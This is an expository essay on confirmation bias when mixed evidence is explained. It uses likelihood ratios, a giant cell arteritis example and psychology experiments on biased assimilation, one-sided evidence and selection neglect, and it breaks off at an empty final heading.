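# Confirmation bias in explanations of uncertain evidence, and whether presenting both sides counteracts it

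## Uncertain evidence and what an explanation of it leaves out

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s in people forming their own judgements. It also matters when one party explains a conclusion to another, as a doctor does to a patient or a computer program to its user. If the evidence is mixed and the explanation cites only the part that supports the conclusion, the audience receives a skewed sample and may then interpret it with biases of its own. One proposed remedy is to present both sides.

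Suppose a doctor suspects that a 66-year-old patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The treatment is a year or more of high-dose steroids, which have harmful side effects, so a wrong diagnosis either way can harm the patient. The patient's jaw aches when chewing, the doctor can feel no pulse in the artery at the temple, and an eye examination shows damage to the optic nerve from poor blood supply. These findings all point towards the disease. But the patient is relatively young for it, and a blood test for inflammation, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR), is below 40 mm per hour, while the disease nearly always raises it above that level.

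A finding's likelihood ratio measures how much it should count as evidence. It is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests* (Van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues, 2020) pooled 68 studies of patients whose doctors suspected giant cell arteritis. Jaw pain on chewing occurred in 37.5% of patients who had the disease and 7.7% of those who did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.9. Any ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis, as with an ESR of 40 or less, which has a ratio of 0.18.

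Headache shows why both percentages matter. It is a classic symptom of arteritis, and 72% of the patients with arteritis had one, but so did 54% of the patients without it. The ratio is only 1.33, so headache is almost worthless as evidence here. (Van der Geest and colleagues suspect this is because headache is often the reason patients are referred to a specialist in the first place.) *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychology, describes a common habit of considering only the first kind of percentage.

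Suppose the doctor tells the patient, "I think you have arteritis, because of your jaw, the missing pulse and your eye." This is a one-sided explanation because it cites only the evidence supporting its conclusion. A for-and-against explanation gives the evidence both supporting and opposing an option, so it would also mention the patient's age and the blood test.

### The arithmetic of mixed evidence

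The rule for combining findings takes one line. Convert the starting probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 0.5 becomes 1 to 1 and 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. Multiply by each likelihood ratio in turn:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Dividing the updated odds by one plus those odds converts them back to a probability. In *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, de Alencar, Helseth and colleagues (2025) remind clinicians that the calculation has to use odds. Multiplying a probability of 0.5 directly by a likelihood ratio of 4 would give 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

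The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, defined the weight of a piece of evidence in *Weight of Evidence* (1985). It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The weight is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it opposes it. The rule for updating then becomes "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Good compared this to the scales of Themis, the Greek goddess of justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative weights in the other. If the weight must depend only on those two probabilities, and separate weights must add, the logarithm is the only function that works, apart from a change of units. Turing measured weight in decibans, using ten times the base-10 logarithm,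 and Good reckoned that one deciban is about the smallest weight a human judge can perceive.

In an example with rounder numbers than the arteritis case, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and there are five independent findings, A to E.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 1 | 0.50 |
| A | 4 | +6.0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | 3 | +4.8 | 12 | 0.92 |
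| C | 2 | +3.0 | 24 | 0.96 |
| D | 1/3 | −4.8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| E | 1/5 | −7.0 | 1.6 | 0.62 |

All five findings together give odds of 1.6, a probability of about 0.62. A, B and C total 13.8 decibans in favor, and D and E total 11.8 against, a difference of only two of the units Good described as barely perceptible. Someone who hears only A, B and C, and assumes they are all the evidence, arrives at odds of 24 and a probability of 0.96. That impression is badly wrong, even though every finding cited is true and given its correct weight. An explainer on the other side could just as truthfully cite only D and E and leave a listener with a probability of 0.06.

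The real ratios for the arteritis patient give a similar result. About 30% of the patients in the pooled studies had the disease. Multiplying the corresponding odds by 4.90 for the jaw, 3.25 for the pulse and 2.15 for the optic nerve raises the probability to 0.94. Including the patient's age (0.48) and the ESR (0.18) lowers it to 0.56. I would not base a patient's treatment on those two figures, because van der Geest and colleagues could not determine whether the ratios can be multiplied together.

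The obstacle is that real symptoms and blood test results are often not independent. Two findings are independent here if, among people with the disease, having one makes the other no more likely, and the same is true among people without it. Good's general formula accounts for this dependence by weighing each new finding given those already counted, so a finding that only repeats an earlier one adds no weight. If B were just A under another name, the odds of disease given all five findings would fall from 1.6 to about 0.53, making the disease less likely than not.

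In a single case, the listener can sometimes be better off without D and E. De Alencar and colleagues discuss a 75-year-old man with crushing chest pain whose estimated chance of a blocked coronary artery fell from 46% to 17% after a completely normal electrocardiogram, even though the artery was blocked. Good proves, with credit to Turing, that the expected weight of new evidence in favour of the truth is never negative. This result concerns averages, and it is a good reason to want more evidence, whichever way it turns out to point. It does not justify an explainer who has already seen which way each finding points and chooses which to present on that basis.

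Good also held that a summary is sufficient if it carries the same weight as the full evidence, and suggested reading "the whole truth" in the courtroom oath this way. A list of A, B and C does not meet this standard, because its weight differs from that of the full evidence. The statement "the findings together favour the disease by 1.6 to 1" does meet it, although it gives the patient nothing to check.

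*The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) refutes a legal argument that fails in the same way. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz had argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband battered his wife, because batterers seldom murder their wives. The argument leaves out the fact that somebody has murdered the wife in this case. Good calculated that, with this fact included, Dershowitz's own statistics make the odds of the husband's guilt about 10 to 1 if he battered her about once a year, before any other evidence is considered.

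### Why explanations are usually selective

Even honest people leave things out of explanations all the time, and listeners mostly don't mind. The computer scientist Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists this selectivity among its main findings and says that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. The obvious reason for leaving things out is brevity. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), explainers present one or two causes and listeners can usually fill in the rest. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that explainers treat a cause as background when the context makes it irrelevant to their purposes or the listener's.

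Leaving things out of an explanation works well when everyone already knows what happened. If a window is broken, "a ball hit it" omits that the glass was thin, but nobody doubts that the window broke. With a diagnosis, the diagnosis itself is in doubt, and a listener who infers the omitted evidence from A, B and C will probably assume that it supports the diagnosis too.

Brevity alone can't explain what gets left out. An explainer with room for only two findings could give the strongest on each side, A and E. Together they yield odds of 0.8, or a probability of 0.44. That is on the wrong side of 0.5, but it is considerably closer to 0.62 than 0.96 is, and it takes one fewer finding.

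The wish to justify a conclusion does more harm. Nickerson distinguishes weighing evidence to reach a conclusion from building a case for one already drawn. Attorneys build cases deliberately, and everyone in the courtroom knows it. Psychologists mostly use the term "confirmation bias" for building a case without noticing. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates this kind of case-building with a friend called Bluster, who always tells you the right decision, confident or not, and then tells you why. Audiences may encourage one-sided arguments. Nickerson reports a study by Jonathan Baron in which many people rated them above two-sided ones.

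The patient's question also contributes to the omission. "Why do you think it's arteritis?" is a request for supporting evidence, and a doctor who replied with the low ESR would seem to have misheard. People's why-questions usually imply a contrast as well (why this diagnosis and not that one?). Miller points out that a contrastive explanation of a recommendation gives the evidence for the recommended option and against its rivals. It still omits the evidence against the recommendation and for the rivals. A patient who wants D and E has to ask something else, such as "what makes you doubt it?"

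### Measuring the harm

Researchers who study advice from people or machines count two kinds of error. Over-reliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting a recommendation that is right. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, who built software that computes weights of evidence for its users, express each as a fraction. Say an aid gives advice on 20 cases and is wrong on 5 of them. A user who follows 3 of the 5 wrong recommendations has an over-reliance of 60%; if the same user rejects 3 of the 15 right ones, under-reliance is 20%. (Where the aid shows no recommendation, the same fractions only record whether the user happened to agree with it.)

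These counts can leave out the harm in the five-finding example entirely. A listener who puts the probability of disease at 0.96 and one who puts it at 0.62 both say "yes, probably the disease", so they are right equally often. They differ in calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. About 62 in a hundred patients with these five findings have the disease, so the listener who says 0.62 is well calibrated and the one who says 0.96 is too confident by 34 percentage points.

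The Brier score measures the effect of that. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and lower is better. Saying 0.96 scores 0.0016 when the disease is present and 0.92 when it is absent. Over many such patients, the listener at 0.96 averages about 0.36 and the listener at 0.62 about 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and said 0.5 every time would score 0.25. So in this example, the listener at 0.96 does worse by this measure with three true findings than with none.

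Overconfidence changes what people do when they need to be well over 50% sure before acting. De Alencar and colleagues would send a patient for an angiogram if the chance of a blocked artery were above 10%, but would give clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause bleeding, only if it were above 75%. With a threshold like 75%, a doctor who estimates the chance at 96% rather than 62% would give the drugs instead of waiting.

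### Omission and biased reading

So far, the listener's only mistake has been to trust that the list is complete. Suppose instead that the explainer supplies all five findings, but the listener gives A, B and C full weight and D and E only half. The odds are then about 6.2 and the probability is 0.86. That is an improvement on 0.96 but still far above 0.62, even though the explainer has left nothing out.

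Omission by the explainer is a different fault from biased reading by the audience. One form of biased reading, documented in experiments, is asymmetric scrutiny, in which people examine evidence against their view longer and more critically than evidence for it. A for-and-against explanation corrects omission because it includes the evidence on both sides. Experiments are needed to tell whether it also reduces biased reading, because readers can discount a finding in the explanation as easily as one they hear elsewhere.

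The faults can also make each other worse. Nickerson concludes that people who treated evidence evenly before taking a position can become highly biased once they have taken one, and an explanation that gives only A, B and C can lead a listener to take a position at 0.96. If the listener learns of D and E afterwards, the order doesn't change the result, which is still odds of 1.6 to 1, or about 0.62. A listener who has all five and stays well above that is misreading complete evidence.

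## How people scrutinise evidence for and against what they believe

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the most cited experiment on this kind of misreading. The researchers recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

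The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which repeated the experiment in 2014, describes the procedure. Students first read a card with only the first study's result and reported how far it had changed their minds, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read how the study worked, what its critics said and how the researchers replied. They rated how well the study had been conducted and how convincing it was, explained their judgements in a short essay, and reported again how their views had changed. They then repeated these steps for the opposing study.

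Both studies looked competent but were open to criticism. One compared neighbouring states, and the other compared crime rates before and after states adopted the death penalty. In the 2014 text of the neighbouring-states study that counted against deterrence, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite, and the authors reply with new pairs, seven of which point the same way. The experimenters varied which method supported deterrence and which counted against it, so a general preference for one method can't explain the students' ratings.

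| How convincing each study was | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it. But the opponents in 1979 rated the study on their own side about zero and the other one lower, so their bias was mostly harshness towards unwelcome evidence.

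After reading everything, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further towards the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further away from it. This polarisation is the famous result. A smaller gap had already appeared when students had seen only the result cards, with supporters reporting an overall move of 0.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 0.5 points away from it. Reading about the methods and criticisms widened the gap. After seeing only the card against deterrence, supporters said it had moved them 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading the details, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour, presumably because the criticisms had given them grounds to dismiss it.

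### Which part survived

The students reported their own changes of mind, and people may not know how much their views have changed. There was also no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture of studies. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, provided comparison groups by randomly assigning people to different mixtures: two studies for deterrence, two against, one of each, or combinations that included studies with inconclusive results. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several figures but does not change the conclusions, gives the number of participants as 686.

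Of these, 118 read one study on each side, exactly as in 1979. They again gave higher ratings to the study that supported their own view, and the changes of opinion they reported widened the gap between the two sides even more than the Stanford students' had.

Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two studies supporting deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two studies against it. Opponents who read one study on each side believed in deterrence slightly more than opponents who read two inconclusive ones, whereas polarisation would have made them believe in it less.

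Guess and Coppock ran two other large experiments. In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they surveyed 2,122 Americans and showed about two-thirds of them a graph linking strict gun laws to either less gun violence or more. The graphs barely changed people's views on specific policies. But among people who had initially favoured stricter laws, the graph linking them to more violence reduced support by seven or eight percentage points. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of raising it who saw two videos in favour wanted an hourly minimum about 60 cents higher than opponents who saw one video on each side. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence.

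Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a few people whose views moved against the evidence, and they speculate that evidence might still drive people apart where opponents routinely insult each other. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), the psychologists Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that some people do go from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often. According to the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication has found polarisation when it measured attitudes before and after people saw the evidence, instead of asking them how much their attitudes had changed.

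So the finding that people rate evidence in a biased way held up, but the claim that mixed evidence typically pushes their views further apart did not. Evidently, people can call a study weak and still be influenced by it. The two claims are easy to confuse because it seems natural that someone who calls a study worthless will ignore it.

However, a belief can move in the right direction without moving far enough. In the five-finding example, the listener who gave D and E only half their weight moved the right way but stopped well short of 0.62. Nobody can say how far a pair of invented studies should move a reader, so these experiments can't rule out such underweighting, but they show no sign of it. Supporters' belief in deterrence shifted about three times as much per adverse study as per favourable one, although some of the difference may be because they were already near the top of the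 scale.

### What people do with an argument they dislike

The ratings show that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, but not how they reach those judgements. Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996) proposes that people more or less accept an argument that fits what they already believe, but search their memories for material to use against one that doesn't. If so, people should take longer to read unwelcome arguments, have more thoughts about them, and come up with more refutations.

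The researchers surveyed 112 University of Michigan students and chose seven issues that divided them fairly evenly, such as the death penalty, hitting children and adoption by gay couples. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read two short arguments on each issue, one on each side. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that courts might sentence innocent people to death. The researchers instructed the students to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and stressed that this was different from agreeing with it.

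On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as the ones they agreed with. A computer recorded how long they kept each argument on screen, about 12 seconds on average. They spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with for all seven issues, and the difference was statistically significant for the same five.

Students then had three minutes to write down their thoughts about one of the conclusions on each issue, and they averaged just under four thoughts. They wrote more when they disagreed with the conclusion, though the difference was clear on only three issues and borderline on a fourth. Two judges who didn't know the students' opinions classified the thoughts as supporting or refuting the conclusion. On five issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion wrote significantly more refutations of it than students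 who agreed with it.

The two issues that did not fit the pattern were the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. These were among the issues students said they knew least about, and Edwards and Smith suggest that the students cared less about defending a view on them.

Unwelcome arguments brought more thoughts to mind than welcome ones. This would not be expected if people's thoughts favoured their own side simply because they mostly remember arguments for it. In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith selected Brown University students with middling scores on a test of facts about the death penalty and showed them one argument against it. Students who disagreed with the argument listed 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings on the subject produced more refutations, and repeated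 themselves more, than students whose views were equally extreme but calmer. An example of such repetition comes from the first experiment, in which one student answered an argument against gay adoption by writing that gay couples could provide as much care as heterosexual ones, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and money.

These results don't show whether students were too hard on the arguments they disliked or too easy on the ones they liked, because the experiments had no correct score to compare the ratings with. On average, students rated the two sides' arguments almost identically, so neither side's arguments were simply better.

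People also demand more evidence for a conclusion that is bad news for them personally, even when they have no settled opinion to defend. Edwards and Smith describe a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who gave people a fake saliva test for a made-up enzyme deficiency that participants believed made people prone to pancreatic disorders. Participants ran the test on themselves and had to decide when it had finished, having been told that this could take from 10 seconds to two minutes. Those whose result indicated the deficiency waited about 30 seconds longer before they accepted that the test was over. They also rated the test as less accurate and came up with more alternative explanations for the result.

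### Leaning before the evidence is in

Even an opinion formed a few minutes earlier can bias how people judge new evidence. The psychologists Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo showed participants Wisconsin's 20-minute video for prospective jurors, which includes an instruction not to reach hasty conclusions. They then gave them the background, opening arguments and a series of sworn witness statements from a mock trial to read. After each piece of evidence, participants marked which party it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end.

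According to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), 75% of the students in the experiments distorted new evidence in favour of the verdict they were leaning towards. So did 85% of 148 people from real jury pools, whose distortion was about twice as large and grew with their confidence in that verdict. These percentages are less dramatic than they sound, since about half of people would probably appear to favour their leading verdict if their ratings varied at random. But chance would not make the distortion grow with confidence. The participants saw the case for both parties and still distorted the later evidence to fit their impression of the earlier evidence.

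In 1999 the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled how small distortions of this kind can add up. In their model, someone starts out undecided between H and its opposite and receives a series of independent signals, each with the same probability, say 60%, of pointing to the truth. Once they lean one way, they misread some of the signals against their current belief, say 30%, as signals for it. They read signals that support their belief correctly, never notice their mistakes, and otherwise update as they should.

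Suppose H is false, but the first signal happens to favour it. Of the signals that follow, 60% will point against H. The person misreads 30% of those, and so sees only 42% of all signals as against H and 58% as for it. The evidence now seems to them to support H, so collecting more of it tends to strengthen their false belief. A run of signals against H can still correct that belief if they read enough of them correctly. But with these numbers, about 23% of people end up convinced of the wrong answer, no matter how many signals they get. Someone who read every signal correctly would eventually settle on the truth.

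For signals that are right with probability *p*, permanent error becomes possible once the chance of misreading exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). That threshold is one in six when signals are 60% accurate and one in three when they are 75% accurate, so weaker evidence takes less misreading to make permanent error possible. A confident recommendation at the start could have the same effect as a misleading first signal.

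Suppose such a person in this model reports four signals for H followed by three against. Taken at face value, these reports leave a surplus of one for H and give it a probability of 0.60. A listener who knows about the 30% misreading rate should arrive at 0.46, because any of the second, third and fourth signals might really have been against H, while the three reported as against H certainly were.

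In the model, a person misreads evidence at the same rate however sure they become. But Carlson and Russo's jurors distorted evidence more as their confidence grew, so real first impressions might be harder to change than these figures suggest.

### When extra doubt is reasonable

People may not be making a mistake when they look harder at evidence against their views. Edwards and Smith partly defend the habit. Searching for flaws takes effort, so it makes sense to search where they are likely, and an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to have them. A researcher whose experiment fails to reproduce a well-established effect will look for what went wrong, while one who gets the expected result will usually move on. MacCoun (1998) notes that the psychologist Jonathan Koehler found evidence in 1993 that scientists endorse such norms. However, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge,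 in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, think it debatable whether the habit is rational and point out that it lets weak hypotheses survive longer than they should.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly distinguishes closer scrutiny from dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that their belief is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading and they need not look at it. Kelly objects in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that this makes what the dogmatist believes depend on the order in which they encounter the evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist will believe whichever one they happen to consult first, perhaps because that authority's office was closer to home, and dismiss the other.

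People in the experiments weren't dogmatists in this sense, because they paid more attention to unwelcome evidence, and the flaws they found may have been real. Kelly grants that this extra scrutiny can still look suspicious, since the same argument might have convinced the same person if they had met it while undecided. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) attributes to him the view that the practice is rational in practical terms, though its title suggests that only some selective scrutiny is fine.

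Suppose someone is 90% confident in a hypothesis H and hears a report from an unfamiliar source. The source is equally likely to be good, meaning it is right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning it is right half the time by luck. If the report goes against H, the chance that the source is good falls from 50% to about 26%. If the report supports H, the chance rises to about 62%. A sensible person will therefore trust a source less for disagreeing with them, so the lopsided ratings in the 1979 study aren't proof of bias on their own.

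But the belief in H has to change too. An adverse report from this source has a probability of 0.3 if H is true and 0.7 if it is false, so it lowers the odds on H from 9 to about 3.9 and the belief from 0.9 to about 0.79. A favourable report has the inverse likelihood ratio, so it raises the odds from 9 to 21 and the belief to about 0.95. The two reports have equal and opposite weights of 3.7 decibans, so one of each, from two separate sources of this kind, should leave the belief at 0.9.

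An easy mistake here is to count doubt about the source twice. The figures of 0.3 and 0.7 already allow for the possibility that the source is useless. Someone who first marks the source down to 0.26 for disagreeing, and then uses that lower figure to weigh its report, will end up at about 0.85 instead of 0.79. If they also mark a favourable source up to 0.62 before weighing its report, one report on each side will move them from 0.9 to about 0.95, when the two reports should cancel out. The same reasoning would move someone who started at 0.1 down to about 0.05, leaving the two people further apart.

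Suppose the person now investigates whether the adverse source is good or useless. About 74% of the time it will be useless, and they can justifiably return to 0.9. The other 26% of the time it will be good, and their belief should fall to 0.5. The average of these outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, is 0.79, the same as before the investigation. Scrutiny can therefore restore confidence in a particular case, but it shouldn't be expected to raise confidence on average. If someone's investigations of unwelcome evidence nearly always leave the belief intact, they have either been lucky or aren't really investigating.

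It is a mistake to treat an unchecked favourable report as though it had passed a check, although leaving it unchecked is reasonable, since checking takes work. The unchecked report justifies a confidence of 0.95, but someone who assumes without looking that the source is the good kind will reach almost 0.99. This is probably the more common mistake, because people make it by omission and don't notice flaws they didn't look for.

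Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argue that two people can reason flawlessly from the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

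This requires the two people to hold different beliefs about some further factor, here the colour of the pieces, that affects what the evidence means. It can't happen if they agree how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Two doctors who accept that a low ESR has a likelihood ratio of 0.18 for arteritis may start and finish with different probabilities of arteritis, but both must lower their estimates.

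Jern and colleagues suggest that the 1979 students might also have assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagreed with them. For example, a supporter might expect half of all studies to find deterrence if it is real, and only a tenth if it isn't. A study that finds deterrence then has a likelihood ratio of 5, because researchers biased against it would rarely report it unless it were real. A study that finds none has a ratio of about 0.56, which is only weak evidence against deterrence, because those researchers would often report that result either way. Together, the two studies multiply the supporter's odds of deterrence by about 2.8, while an opponent with the opposite suspicion would divide their own odds by the same amount.

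Discounting a study because its researchers seem biased is coherent if the person applies that suspicion consistently. Someone who believes that the researchers are biased against deterrence should discount their next adverse study, but should also be impressed by any favourable one. A person who remembers the bias only when a study contradicts their view is using it as an excuse. This account also explains a divergence that Guess and Coppock did not find when they looked for it with better measurements.

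Dorst's *Rational Polarization* gives a test that people can apply to themselves. Under the standard assumptions of probability theory, nobody can reasonably expect new evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average, whatever their background beliefs. The person at 0.9 should expect a 66% chance of a favourable report, which would move them to 0.95, and a 34% chance of an adverse one, which would move them to 0.79. The average is 0.9. Dorst argues that there are exceptions when it is unclear how one ought to respond to the evidence. Someone who can tell, before reading the case for and against their opinion, that they will finish more convinced should either be more convinced now or distrust the way they are about to read.

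## Why evidence from one side makes readers too confident

People who know they have heard only one side of a dispute could allow for the other side without hearing it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether they do. They gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes adapted from real cases. In one, a union representative visits a drugstore to talk to its employees. The manager tells him to meet them in a back room during their breaks. The union contract allows this rule, but the store has never enforced it. The representative refuses, the manager has him arrested for trespassing, and he later sues for false arrest.

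Everyone read a neutral paragraph of background on each case. About a quarter of the students, the "jurors", also read a paragraph or two of argument from each side and voted for one side. The rest read only the background for two cases, also read the plaintiff's arguments for two others, and also read the defendant's arguments for the last two. They predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors made the same prediction about one another.

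The readers who saw only one side should have been able to allow for the other. They were told repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had read both sides, and they knew that their own side had been chosen at random. The arguments added no facts to the background and were easy to predict. For example, anyone who had read about the drugstore could guess that its lawyers would point to the union contract.

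Even so, the students leaned towards the side they had read. They predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. The jurors predicted 11.3. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only readers was half a vote in one case and almost six votes in another. It tended to be widest where the two sides' arguments were about equally persuasive, but six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

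The students also gave a low and a high estimate for each case, so that they felt 90% sure the true number lay between the two. Someone who has heard only one side has more to be unsure about and should give a wider range. But the students who read only one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors did, 10.4 votes compared with 11.1. A later experiment found a difference of the same size.

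Reading only one side's arguments made students more confident but not more accurate. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments misjudged the share of jurors who voted for the plaintiff by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the jurors themselves. Those who read only the defendant's arguments did as well as the jurors, but probably partly by luck. The jurors overestimated the plaintiff's support by about nine points, so leaning towards the defendant brought predictions closer to the truth.

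In another experiment, 203 students watched actors argue two of the cases on video for nearly four minutes a side. The one-sided groups still differed by nearly five votes, so fuller arguments did not eliminate the effect of hearing only one side.

Asking readers a single question about the missing side reduced the gap much more. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 Stanford students one side of the same two cases in writing. Half of them made their predictions as usual, and the gap was 7.1 votes. The other half first rated whether they expected the missing arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap fell to 2.7, although the question gave them no new information. On average they rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so they had evidently failed to consider it until asked, rather than judged its case to be poor.

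Most readers of an explanation get no warning that a side is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and a neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the three arguments on only one side. Merging was recommended by 55% of those who read everything, about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against it. People who read one side thought their information was as adequate as the full group did, and they were more confident in their recommendations (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

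These readers did not clearly make a mistake. Three arguments for merging and none against justify more confidence than three of each, if you have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The students who read the legal disputes knew that a side was missing, so their confidence is better evidence of a mistake.

One-sided evidence does not always make people more confident in the side it supports. In research by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, people who received weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought it less likely than people who received none (Brown University, 2011).

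### What an ideal reader would infer

In the five-finding example, A, B and C alone give odds of 24. Suppose a reader hears only those three, but knows that there are five findings and that the explainer reports every finding that supports the conclusion. The reader can then infer that the other two do not support it.

To use that inference, the reader needs a likelihood ratio for a finding whose direction is known and whose strength is not. Say that findings of this kind support the hypothesis 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. They then go against it 20% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, so the ratio for an opposing finding is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Two of them give

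24 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1.5

which is a probability of 0.60. The actual ratios of 1/3 and 1/5 give 0.62, so this reader comes within two percentage points of the right answer without seeing either finding.

The match is this close only because 1/4 happens to be a good guess. A guess of 1/2 for each finding would give 0.86, and a guess of 1/10 would give 0.19. A reader in this position knows which way to adjust their estimate but has much less idea how far.

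The inference is also weaker if the explainer may have left findings out for innocent reasons. Suppose the explainer omits all the opposing findings and, to save time, a random half of the supporting ones. A finding then goes unreported 60% of the time if the hypothesis is true (20% because it opposes the hypothesis, 40% for brevity) and 90% if the hypothesis is false. Each missing finding now has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 instead of 1/4, and the reader should end with a probability of about 0.91 that the hypothesis is true.

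Patients seldom know how many findings exist. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses cases where the audience can't tell how much data the other party holds. A persuader's best strategy is then roughly to make a claim, possibly exaggerated, and release a selection of data that resembles what would be expected if the claim were true. A true claim usually comes with a few unfavourable results, so a careful persuader might include some. A list that includes a couple of opposing findings may therefore still be incomplete.

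### Why the missing evidence doesn't come to mind

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) describes an experiment at the University of Bonn in which people could work out what was missing with simple arithmetic. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were paid for estimating their average accurately. Participants saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

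In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so they would average 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. This group's mean answer was 119. A comparison group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and its mean answer was 110.

Across all rounds, answers fell about halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers, but very few participants consistently gave halfway answers. About half of the participants used a method consistent enough to identify, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them entirely. Practice rounds in which people learned the true answer didn't reduce the error.

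The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, since almost 80% of people answered correctly when Enke asked them directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut average neglect from 50% to 30%, where 100% means ignoring the hidden numbers completely. In another comparison, every hidden number was 70. People who had to average visible numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114 neglected the hidden numbers more than people who saw four 130s. Enke concludes that many people never think of the unseen evidence, and that working on the visible evidence makes them less likely to. A patient trying to follow what an optic nerve has to do with an aching jaw may likewise fail to think of evidence they haven't been shown.

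Economists call this error selection neglect, and some now build it into their theories. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) assumes an audience that treats the evidence it sees as if nobody had selected it. The paper presents this assumption as a simplified extreme, citing experiments by Jin and colleagues (2021) and Farina and colleagues (2026) in which people were too trusting and partly neglected selection.

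Enke's hint and the question about the missing legal arguments both worked because they made people think about something they could already estimate. A similar reminder helps a patient less, because the patient still doesn't know whether to divide the odds by 4 or by 100. Showing the patient D and E provides that information.

### How explaining a claim affects belief in it

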